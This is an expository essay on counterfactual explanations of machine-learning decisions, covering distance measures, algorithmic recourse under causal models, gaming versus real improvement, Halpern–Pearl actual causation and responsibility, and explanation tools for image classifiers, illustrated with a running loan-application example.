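*It Simply Does Not Add Up* (Morreau, 2010) argues that there is no good way to combine similarities in different respects into an overall similarity. Distances in space can be combined because a step north can make up for a step east. But Morreau finds it hard to believe that if someone who resembles you gained a little weight, he could resemble you as closely as before by becoming a certain amount warmer or cooler.

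He supports this with a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, in which respects of similarity take the place of voters. He assumes that an overall comparison between two things depends only on how they compare in each respect, and that a thing at least as similar in every respect is at least as similar overall. It follows that one respect must be a "dictator", meaning that anything more similar in that respect is at least as similar overall, however different it is in the others. Measuring similarity in each respect with numbers doesn't avoid this result if, as he assumes, each respect has its own arbitrary unit and zero point.

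Comparing one feature at a time can't settle which of the three changes to the loan application is nearest, because each alters a different feature and leaves the other two alone. Making income the dictator would count the extra years in the job and the smaller debt as at least as close as the higher income, but it would not decide between those two. Oddly, it would also count an application with the same income, no debt and thirty years in the job as at least as close as one that only added a penny to her income.

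In *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, Kroedel and Huber reply that a weighted sum of similarities on a common numerical scale avoids the theorem. They imagine a department that hires Alice, who has written one book and forty articles. Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. If Alice had declined, the department would have chosen Brenda. But if Alice and Brenda had written only two articles each, it would have chosen Charlotte. Both results follow if a book counts as much as any number of articles from 3 to 39. Kroedel and Huber think the exchange rates in Morreau's examples are vague, not missing. For example, if someone much hotter than you gained a kilogram, they would need to cool down only a little to resemble you as much as before, but if they gained a hundred kilograms, they would need to cool down far more.

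They seem right that the theorem does not rule out weighted sums, and many distance functions are weighted sums. But in their example, the department's preferences determine what a book is worth. The lender's equivalent is its formula, in which a year in the job is worth £4,000 of income or £2,000 of debt. At those rates, the applicant's three possible changes tie, because each is worth exactly the 12 points she lacked. The model's own weights therefore can't determine which change is nearest if the program just adds the changes up.

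### Changing someone's race or gender

Exchange rates are especially hard to justify when one of the features is race or gender. One of Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals for law students changed both exam score and race. Comparing this with a change in score alone requires a distance function that treats a change of race as equal to some number of exam points.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, question whether such changes make sense. To judge their example, "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan", we have to imagine Nora with a different race and everything else the same, so we need to know what race is. Some philosophers deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Others think history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that we can then change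 a person's race without changing anything else about her. They conclude that the method may fit only the view that race is a biological trait, which they regard as scientifically outdated.

Supporters of counterfactuals about race have suggested changing only how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either.

Their argument is strongest against claims about what would have happened to Nora. Whatever race is, anyone with access to a model that has race as an input can change that input and see whether the verdict changes. The result shows whether the model used the input in her case, but not how a lender would have treated a white Nora, whose life might have been different in many other ways.

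They also deny that anyone can judge which worlds are most similar from a "view from nowhere". They ask designers to state what they take race to be, which similarities they count and why, and whom the choice might harm.

### Closeness for a purpose

Wachter and colleagues declined to say which distance is best, and suggested giving people several counterfactuals based on different choices. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan, mainly because of his age. The bank would have approved the loan if he were five to ten years younger, or if he had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The change in age should be the nearest alternative if he wants to know why the bank refused him, but the distance function should treat that change as impossible if he wants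 to know what to do next.

The loan applicant's purpose matters in the same way. If she needs the money this year, three more years in the job is the furthest of her three options, even though it is the nearest in raw units. If she wants to know how she differs from other applicants, typical spreads are a sensible measure of distance, provided the lender compares her with the right people.

No distance measure considered here is right for every purpose. Raw units depend on how the lender keeps its records, typical spreads depend on which people it includes, and the model's own weights produce a tie. Probability is perhaps the best candidate for a neutral measure, since how likely a person's circumstances were to have been different is partly a question of fact. But that likelihood also depends on which circumstances we hold fixed, and the most likely difference may not be the one the person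 wants to know about.

Some distances clearly suit a given purpose better than others, so the choice of distance is not arbitrary. Lewis could leave similarity vague because people in conversation usually know which similarities matter to each other. An applicant reading a refusal letter does not know which similarities the lender's program uses. If the letter says that £12,000 more income was the *smallest* change that would have got her the loan, it should also say how the lender measured the size of a change.

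## Is the counterfactual about the model or about the world?

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 52, and she finds a new job that pays that. When she reapplies, her time in the job has fallen from 2 years to 0. Her score is 52 + 0 − 20 = 32, and the lender refuses her again. The lender's statement was true, because the model approves the input (52, 2, 10), but changing jobs did not produce that input.

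She could have taken the statement to mean any of three things:

- The model would have approved an application that differed from hers only in having an income of 52.
- The lender would have approved her if she had done something to raise her income to 52.
- With an income of 52 she would have repaid the loan, which is the outcome the lender is trying to predict.

Running the model on a changed input can test the claim about the model, but not the claims about her actions or repayment.

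The story of the new job, in which the counterfactual about income understated the change the applicant needed, adapts an example from *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). The paper points out that a counterfactual can also overstate the change. Suppose each further year in the applicant's present job adds 2 to her income. After two years she would earn 44 and have 4 years in the job, so she would score 44 + 16 − 20 = 40 and get the loan. The counterfactual about the model holds her income at 40, so it gives three more years, which is one more than she needs.

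How long a change takes also matters. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could get credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait.

### From changed inputs to interventions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, identify two assumptions that people make when they treat the nearest counterfactual as advice. They assume that a person who makes the listed changes will end up with the listed features, and that a nearer set of features takes less effort to reach. The paper proves that the first assumption generally holds only if the features a person acts on don't influence any of the others. Otherwise the person has to keep the others from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. In one example, a model predicts that rice farmers would get a better yield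 from a paddy at a higher altitude if nothing else changed. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield may not improve after the move.

Their solution is to search for the cheapest actions instead of the nearest input. They treat each action as an intervention in a structural causal model, so that a change in one feature also changes whatever depends on it. The program has to

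minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here A is a set of actions, h is the lender's model, x is the person's current features, and x_A is what those features would be after the actions. F is the set of equations in the causal model, and F_A is the same set after the interventions. The program can also require the actions to be feasible and the resulting features to be plausible.

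Calculating x_A takes three steps, which Pearl called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the applicant's income follows the equation

income = 2 × (years in job) + u

where u stands for everything else that affects her pay. Abduction works out u from what we know about her. She earns 40 after 2 years, so u is 36. Action sets her years in the job to 4. Prediction then recalculates her income as 8 + 36 = 44, and the lender's model gives the new application a score of 40.

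The equation alone doesn't determine what happens if she changes jobs. An intervention that sets income to 52 overrides the equation for income but leaves her years in the job at 2, so the model approves her. This describes a raise from her present employer well. A new job changes both features, and Karimi and colleagues leave such actions for later work. So a causal model can still lead to bad advice if its interventions don't match what people can do.

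In the paper's loan example, an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 needs salary + 5 × savings to reach $225,000, and is $25,000 short. If only one of the two changed, the applicant would need another $5,000 in savings or a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, and the two together are just enough. By the paper's measure of effort, getting this raise takes about half as much as saving the $5,000 directly.

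The researchers also tried the method on German credit records. For one 32-year-old man whom the model classed as risky, the older approach recommended waiting six years. The new one recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 people, the older recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the new method picks the actions that require the least effort according to its causal equations. If those equations are right, the older recommendations can't require less effort, so only the size of the saving was in doubt. The researchers had also estimated the equations themselves, by linear regression.

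### When nobody knows the equations

Karimi and colleagues admit that people rarely know the true causal model. In a follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations, however much data they have.

Even a randomized experiment may not show what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose an employer assigns people to a training course at random. Half of those who take it later earn 40 and half earn 52, and the same is true of those who don't take it. Perhaps the course makes no difference to anyone. Or perhaps it raises the income of everyone who would otherwise have earned 40 and lowers the income of everyone who would have earned 52. The data would look the same, because nobody both takes the course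 and skips it. But if someone skipped it and earns 40, taking it would have left them at 40 in the first case and raised them to 52 in the second. The proof uses a similar pair of causal models, which make the same predictions for every possible observation and experiment. But for one particular case, one model predicts the lowest possible value of a variable and the other predicts the highest.

Karimi and colleagues therefore settle for advice that will probably work. One of their methods assumes that each feature is some unknown function of its causes plus noise that follows a bell curve. It averages over all the functions that could fit the data, which gives a range of likely results for this particular person. The other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the person in every feature that the action doesn't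 influence. Both can add a safety margin that puts the expected result some way past the decision boundary.

These methods were tested on simulated loan applicants, for whom the true equations were known. With one lender's model, advice from a simpler method, which fitted linear equations and treated them as correct, worked only 19% of the time. Advice from averaging over possible functions worked every time, and advice from the methods based on similar people worked 93% or 94% of the time. The more reliable advice also had a higher average cost, at 18.0 for the averaging method and about 22 to 24 for the methods based on similar people, compared with 15.4 for the linear method. With two other lenders' models, the linear method's advice worked 80% and 94% of the time.

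In all these tests, the methods started with the correct causal graph, a map of how features influence one another, and no hidden factor influenced several features. A real lender would have to assume both. It might more easily defend the claim that time in a job affects income than the claim that each year adds exactly 2, but either could be wrong.

### Raising the score without improving the outcome

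The applicant could also borrow 6 from her sister to pay down her debt. If the lender's form has no field for money owed to relatives, her recorded debt falls to 4 and her score rises to 40. The lender approves her, although she owes as much as before and is presumably no more likely to repay. A causal model of the three features would not reveal the problem, because repayment isn't one of them.

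In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup call the lender's new decision "acceptance" and a real change in the outcome "improvement". Acceptance without improvement is gaming the model. In their example, a hospital uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. Taking cough drops may change the prediction for a visitor, but it doesn't change whether he has Covid. An ordinary counterfactual explanation could recommend the cough drops, and so could Karimi and colleagues' causal method, because both are designed only to change the prediction.

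This can happen even when the feature isn't an effect of the outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes a car insurer whose model predicts low risk for minivan owners, because defensive drivers tend to own minivans. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a better prediction but doesn't drive any more safely.

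The hospital could make its model ignore symptoms, but the predictions would become less accurate. König and colleagues change the advice instead. They add the outcome itself to the causal model and look for the cheapest action that makes a good outcome likely enough:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 means the outcome is good (for example, the visitor is not infected), and γ is a probability chosen in advance, such as 0.95. Only actions that change a cause of the outcome can help, so the program might recommend a vaccination but never cough drops.

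The visitor also wants the model to let him in. König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables, the best possible predictor stays accurate on average for people who change only causes of the outcome. So if an action gives a group of similar people a 95% chance of a good outcome, their average score afterwards will be 0.95. A model that accepts everyone who scores above 0.5 will then accept at least 90% of the group, because the average would be below 0.95 if more than a tenth scored 0.5 or less.

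They compared the three kinds of advice in four simulated settings. In one, an employer's model predicted applicants' programming skill from their degrees, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). The model accepted the applicants who made these changes, but almost none became better programmers. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience, and most applicants who did so improved. When every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse led to improvement about half the time, because its recommendations only had to get people past a threshold of 0.5.

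Improvement took more effort. The new method's recommendations required an average effort of 4.2 or 4.3, depending on the version, compared with 1.8 for ordinary counterfactuals and 1.3 or 1.7 for causal recourse. But the new method's recommendations nearly always still worked when the researchers trained another, equally accurate model on the same data, while the recommendations that took less effort usually did not.

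All of this assumes that the program has accurate information about what causes the outcome, which is hard to get when the outcome is as vague as being a good employee. The researchers don't claim that gaming is always wrong, since some models make predictions that nobody should make. But a lender that recommends gaming promises to approve people without any reason to think they will repay.

### The case for ignoring causes

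The final version of Wachter and colleagues' definition makes the assumption of independence explicit. It describes what the score would have been if some variables had been different "and all other variables had remained constant". They knew this was naive as a description of the world, and gave two main reasons for accepting it.

People can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. Suppose the applicant really earned 52 and a clerk typed 40. When she reads that an income of 52 would have been enough, she knows which entry to dispute. Correcting it changes nothing else on the form, so the counterfactual is right to hold the other inputs fixed, and a causal model of her career would be unhelpful. But errors can be related. If the lender had mixed up her file with someone else's, all three numbers might be wrong.

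Their other reason is that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain. In their diabetes example, a hospital would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect each other, and then explain this to patients. They thought a causal model might help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, but that counterfactuals could be useful without one. The later proof that no amount of data can guarantee the right equations supports their claim that accurate models are hard to build.

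They also never meant a counterfactual to describe how the world works. Their statements "only describe S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality", where S is the decision-maker. For example, if S trusts someone because he is a Capricorn, it can be true that S would not have trusted him had he been born in another month, even though his star sign has no effect on his honesty.

This is a good defence of counterfactuals as a way to understand or contest a decision. It doesn't work for the third use that Wachter and colleagues proposed, helping people get a better decision next time, because that depends on what happens when people act. They partly recognised this, and suggested calculating the effect of changing income and career together. Karimi and colleagues suggest that "contrastive" is perhaps a better name than "counterfactual" for methods that ignore causal structure.

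Readers may not notice the limits of a claim about the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. Others learned this and also read a counterfactual for each of nine features, for example that the system would have put Tom's salary at £30,000 or more if he had kept a plant in his office. A control group heard nothing about AI.

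Those who read the counterfactuals were significantly more willing than either of the other groups to recommend that Tom make such changes to earn more. Compared with people who had seen only the prediction, they did not think the features were significantly better predictors of salary. They seem to have gone straight from a claim about the model to a claim about Tom's actual salary. The effect was fairly small, and it was not significant for education and employment sector, which people already expected to matter. Some participants may also have recommended the changes because they had little other information.

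A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect and tested a remedy. When a note warned participants that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what causes a higher salary, they were no more willing to recommend the changes than people who had seen only the prediction.

### Which claim answers "why?"

If the applicant wants to know why the model refused her, she needs a claim about the model. It doesn't matter whether she could have reached an income of 52 without changing jobs, because she is asking what the verdict depended on, not what she should do. (Whether advice can also explain a decision is a separate question.)

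But she may want to know how she came to be refused, and the reason may be something earlier in her life. Suppose she spent three years caring for her father and started her present job only when he recovered. Without that break, she would have had five years in the job on the same pay, and her score would have been 40. The break may be the best explanation of her refusal, but no counterfactual about the model can mention it, because it isn't one of the three features. So an explanation sometimes needs the causes of a model's inputs as well as the relationship between the inputs and the output. Karimi and colleagues say in their survey that an explanation needs only that relationship, and that only a recommendation also needs the causes.

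Claims about actions can mislead people about the model, and the reverse is also true. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would be approved after two more years in her job. She would be wrong to conclude that the model approves anyone with an income of 40, 4 years in the job and a debt of 10, because that application scores 36, which is 4 points too low. She would gain the other 4 points from raises during those two years.

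Advice about improving the real outcome can hide what the model relied on. König and colleagues imagine someone who can't get into an event because a model has linked their country of origin to a high risk of Covid. The link is not causal, so a program that looks only for ways to reduce the real risk would recommend a vaccination and never mention the country. The researchers would therefore also tell the person that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they had come from another country. The person can't change their country of origin, but knowing that it affected the prediction gives them grounds to object.

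## Which features caused the decision when several would have been enough?

A stricter lender ignores income and refuses anyone who has recently defaulted on a loan or who owes more than 20. An applicant has a recent default and owes 25. The lender would still have refused her for the debt if she had not defaulted, and for the default if she had owed only 20. A common test for a cause, in law and philosophy, is that the outcome would not have happened but for it. Neither the default nor the debt passes this "but-for" test, even though something on her form clearly caused the refusal.

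Philosophers call such cases overdetermined. A search for the nearest valid counterfactual finds that she would have got the loan with no default and a debt of 20. But a lender that refuses only people with *both* problems could truthfully tell her the same thing. She can tell the two lenders apart only if she also knows that no smaller change would have been enough. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* that methods that supply only counterfactuals miss these cases because they give no equation showing how the features combine.

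### Actual causes

Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, replaced the but-for test with a more flexible one, which they stated for structural causal models. The stricter lender's model needs only one equation, on which the lender refuses if there is a default or a high debt. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of the definition. In all of them, a fact or combination of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

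- The facts and the outcome are both true.
- The outcome would have been different if the facts had been different, given some permitted treatment of the other variables.
- The combination contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it meets the other conditions alone.

The original version, from 2001, lets us change other variables during the test. To test the default, we can suppose that the applicant owes only 20. The lender then refuses her with the default and approves her without it, so the default is a cause. The debt is a cause for the same reason. (A further clause checks that the supposed cause still produces the outcome after these changes.)

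Halpern's modified version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. If we hold the debt at 25, removing the default does not change the verdict, so the default is not a cause. Removing both problems changes the verdict, and both removals are needed. The cause is therefore the default and the debt together, and each is only "part of a cause".

Halpern sees an advantage in each version. The original fits how people ordinarily speak, since they would call the default a cause. But it gives the same answer for the lender that refuses only people with both problems, where the default and the debt each pass the but-for test. The modified version gives different answers for the two lenders.

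The original version also counts too many things as causes. Suppose that A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. It counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005 to exclude this case, but other problem cases remained. If a candidate wins an election 17–2, the tightened version counts the two opposing voters among the causes of the victory only if there is a third candidate on the ballot, even one nobody votes for. The modified version counts neither A's loading nor the opposing voters as causes. Halpern does not claim to have shown that it is the right definition, and knows of no convincing way to show this for any definition.

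The order of events can matter as well. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, though either would have been enough. To distinguish the two throws, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause.

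A lender's program could work the same way. Suppose it checks for defaults first and stops when it finds one, so it never checks this applicant's debt. If the causal model includes a variable for whether the program rejected her over debt, the default is the only cause of the refusal. But a program that always checks both would give the same verdict on every possible application. Submitting altered applications can't distinguish the two programs, so a black-box explanation can't establish which one the lender used or what the actual cause was.

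### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turned the original definition into a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A feature's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on that feature. If the feature is not a cause at all, its degree is 0. At the stricter lender, the default makes the difference once we change the debt, so k is 1 and the default's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The debt's is also 1/2. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters have to switch sides before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six has a degree of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people share out responsibility.

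An applicant can't tell from a feature's degree of 1/2 whether that feature would have been enough by itself to get her refused. For the starter loan described earlier, which limited income to 50 and time in the job to 4 years, reducing the debt was enough by itself to get approval, but income and years had to change together. Debt therefore has a degree of 1, and income and years have 1/2 each, the same as the two problems at the stricter lender. But a recent default guarantees refusal at the stricter lender whatever the applicant owes, while an income of 40 doesn't guarantee refusal for the starter loan, because the applicant could pay off her debt.

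The degree also depends on which values the model allows. Without the starter loan's limits, any one of the three features could have got her the loan on its own, so each has a degree of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a more extreme example, in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and a second controls one. The second voter has a degree of 1/2 if the first can split his votes evenly, because that one change makes the single vote decisive, and a degree of 0 if the first has to cast all his votes the same way.

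One response is to exclude far-fetched changes. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that equations alone are not enough to define causes and added a theory of what normally happens. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The first two versions of the definition make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because the antidote would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. We can reject this result if poisoned coffee is less normal than what actually happened. But someone must then decide what counts as normal, and for a loan application that is no easier than choosing a distance function.

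The computer scientist Leopoldo Bertossi and others have used degrees of responsibility to score the features in tabular data, such as loan forms. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives the formula for features with two possible values, and notes that a program can compute the score without access to the model's internals. The formula is less informative when features have many values, because the score depends only on whether *some* value would change the decision. It doesn't reflect that our original applicant would have got her loan with a debt of 4 but not with a debt of 5. Her income, job and debt all get the same score of 1, however large a change each would need.

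### What the applicant already knows

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. For cases where someone doesn't, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that person considers possible. For example, if ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that one has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

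Halpern and Pearl's definition of an explanation also depends on what the person asking knows. As Miller restates it, she must accept that the outcome happened. An explanation is then a fact that is a cause of the outcome in every situation she considers possible where that fact holds, with nothing unnecessary included. She must also have been unsure of the fact, so a cause she already knew about is not an explanation for her.

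Suppose the applicant knows the stricter lender's rule but not what is in her file, which might show a default, a high debt or both. Under the original definition of a cause, either "you have a recent default" or "you owe 25" then counts as an explanation on its own. But if the lender mentions only the default, she may wait for it to drop off her record, reapply, and find that her debt still rules her out.

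Halpern later revised this definition too. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives the revised version, in which an explanation must guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration but only has to include part of an actual cause. The default and the debt each qualify, because either one guarantees refusal regardless of the other. So neither problem alone is a cause of the refusal under Halpern's modified definition, but each alone explains it. This seems a reasonable answer to "why did you refuse me?", since either problem was enough.

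Naming only one of the problems is a worse answer to "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", because approval required both to be absent. Miller's contrastive version of the framework handles this better. A contrastive cause is a pair of different values for the same variables. The actual value must be part of a cause of the fact (refusal), and the other value must be part of a cause of the foil (approval) in some hypothetical version of the case. For this applicant, the pairs are a default rather than no default, and a debt of 25 rather than 20. Miller proves that making all the changes in such a list would bring about the foil, so the full list can't leave out an obstacle to approval.

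This puts Lipton's difference condition into equations, including for questions about a single case. Miller then adds the same requirement about knowledge, so an explanation should give only the pairs that the person asking doesn't already know. If a program labels a picture of a seven-legged spider "unknown", someone who can see its eight eyes may need to be told only that it has seven legs rather than eight.

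### Several explanations for one picture

Image classifiers' decisions are often overdetermined, because different parts of a picture can each be enough for the same label. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that still gets the original label when a fixed colour covers all the others. Finding such sets exactly is impractical, since a picture with n pixels has 2ⁿ combinations of covered and uncovered pixels. Their program, ReX, which builds on *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), looks for approximate ones.

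ReX divides the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier with different combinations of them covered. Each rectangle's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be covered, with the label unchanged, before covering this one changes it. ReX then subdivides the rectangles that matter and repeats this until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels. It averages the results from 20 random starting divisions, then uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

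On ImageNet photographs, with the ResNet50 classifier, ReX's explanations covered an average of 3.3% of the picture, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers, and 6.5% for LIME, which fits a simple model around the case. With a vision transformer as the classifier, ReX needed 17%. It took about six seconds per picture. The comparison favors ReX, because the other tools only rank pixels and were not designed to find minimal sets. A separate test used black patches placed so that they did not change the label. With ResNet50, an average of 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

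A tool that gives only one explanation can miss a fault in the model. In Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two patches that include part of the racket are each enough for that label, with a confidence of about 0.23. A patch of the player's shorts is also enough, with a confidence of 0.25. The but-for test would not reveal this, since covering the shorts leaves the racket visible.

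The program MULTEX found at least two explanations that did not overlap for about 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs. When each explanation had to reach at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence, it did so for 48%. A single image can have an enormous number of explanations. If a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green, every set containing exactly half the pixels of an all-green picture is an explanation.

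### Enough against what background?

These patches are enough only when a particular colour covers the rest of the picture, and uncovering a few more pixels can change the label. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. The classifier labels one small patch of a ladybird photograph "ladybug" on its own. When they uncover at most 20 more pixels, the label changes to a young newt. The complete photograph is labelled "ladybug" again.

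Kelly and Chockler look for sets of pixels that are both sufficient to produce the label and necessary, so that covering them changes it. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, covering one such set around the muzzle changes the label to "guenon", another monkey, which suggests that the classifier used those pixels to tell the two apart. They also require some sets to reproduce the classifier's original confidence. Sufficient sets took up about 4% of a picture on average, while sets that met all three requirements took up about 53%. A small patch may therefore be enough to produce the label but not the original confidence.

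The stronger explanations also have to be approximated. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a given set of pixels is exactly an explanation of any of these kinds is co-NP-complete, and therefore intractable unless P = NP.

White and colleagues object to covering parts of a picture with black, which may create a picture unlike anything in the training data, or with a blur, which may leave too much of the original visible. Their program instead generates a healthy version of a diseased chest X-ray and replaces parts of the original with the matching healthy parts. This shows which parts led the classifier to label the X-ray diseased rather than healthy. On their own measure of how well tools located the disease, the program did 27% better on average than methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. But its explanations depend on how realistic the generated X-ray is.

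The same choice arises with a loan form. If we replace the original applicant's debt of 10 with 0, her score rises to 48 and the lender approves her, so the debt seems to have made the difference. If we replace it with 8, perhaps because that is what a typical applicant owes, she scores 32 and is still below the threshold.

### Do independent features make the causal model trivial?

ReX and MULTEX use causal models with only two layers, the pixels and the label, in which no pixel influences another. Chockler and colleagues argue that this is accurate for images, because covering a cat's ear does not change its eye, but they accept that it is only an approximation for tabular data.

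When features are independent, much of the Halpern–Pearl definition is redundant. Holding the other features at their actual values changes nothing, because they would have kept those values anyway. Kelly and Chockler prove that an actual cause in the modified sense is then a minimal set of features that can flip the verdict, which Ignatiev and colleagues call a "why not?" explanation. They also prove that an explanation relative to every possible input is the same as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the verdict. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, similarly finds that very different notions of cause and explanation become indistinguishable under independence.

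For a black-box tool, the theory of actual causes adds little beyond the degree of responsibility. Independence is still the right assumption for a claim about the model, but results like the one about Suzy and Billy need variables between the input and the decision, which these tools leave out. Examples of such variables are a lender's separate checks or the layers of a network.

Features usually can't be assumed independent in a claim about what happens when people act. Beckers adapts Karimi and colleagues' loan example, in which an applicant needs income + 5 × savings to exceed 225,000, and savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, for a total of 250,000. The bank tells him that his income and deposit are enough, so he concludes that he doesn't need such high savings and spends 20,000 of them.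 His total falls to 150,000, and the bank refuses him.

One remedy is to give only explanations that hold whatever values the other variables take. Savings of 45,001, for example, are enough at any income. Beckers prefers to keep the weaker explanations but list the variables that nobody may interfere with, which here would include savings. Similarly, advice to our original applicant to stay in her job for two more years should mention that it depends on her annual raises.

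## Which of the many valid counterfactuals is the explanation?

The original applicant, with an income of 40, 2 years in her job and a debt of 10, would have got the loan if her income had been 52, if she had been in her job for 5 years, or if her debt had been 4. An income of 46 with a debt of 7 would also have been enough, as would an income of 44 with 4 years in the job. She could also split the 12 points she lacked between income and debt in infinitely many ways, by raising her income by t, for any t from 0 to 12, and lowering her debt by (12 − t)/2. Any point past the decision boundary is valid too, such as an income of 70.

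An income of 70 is more than she needed. A counterfactual is minimal if undoing any part of it would bring back the refusal. An income of 52 passes this test, as does an income of 46 with a debt of 7, and so do infinitely many others. A stricter test requires the set of changed features to be minimal, regardless of their new values. Changing income alone can reverse the refusal, so income and debt together are not a minimal set. The only minimal sets are the three single features.

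A letter that mentions only the income of 52 suggests that she earns too little, one that mentions only the five years suggests that she is too new to her job, and one that mentions only the debt of 4 suggests that she has borrowed too much.

Programs that search for counterfactuals can give different explanations of the same decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares the results of several programs for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the one for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) reports high levels of disagreement across 40 datasets and more than 192,000 explanations. Someone with several programs to choose from could usually get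 a particular feature into the explanation or keep it out.

### Giving several at once

Wachter and colleagues had suggested that a varied set of counterfactuals may often help people more than the single closest one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a program called DiCE that searches for such a set. It looks for k counterfactuals, c₁ to c_k, that together minimise

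(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms work much as they do in the search for a single counterfactual, with y as the desired verdict. But here the loss falls to zero once an input is safely past the threshold, because maximizing the score would require larger changes than necessary.

The last term rewards diversity. K is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and each entry is 1/(1 + the distance between the row's counterfactual and the column's). Its determinant, det(K), is a single number calculated from the whole table. For two counterfactuals at distance D, it is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Suppose we measure distance by dividing the difference in each feature by its typical spread, which was 8 for income and 6 for debt, and adding the results. The applicant's counterfactuals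 with an income of 52 and with a debt of 4 are then 2.5 apart and score 0.92. Incomes of 52 and 53 are only 0.125 apart and score 0.21, so the program would choose the first pair unless the second were much closer to her actual application.

After the search, an optional step resets slightly changed features to their original values as long as the decision stays the same. Users can also limit a feature's range or forbid changes to it.

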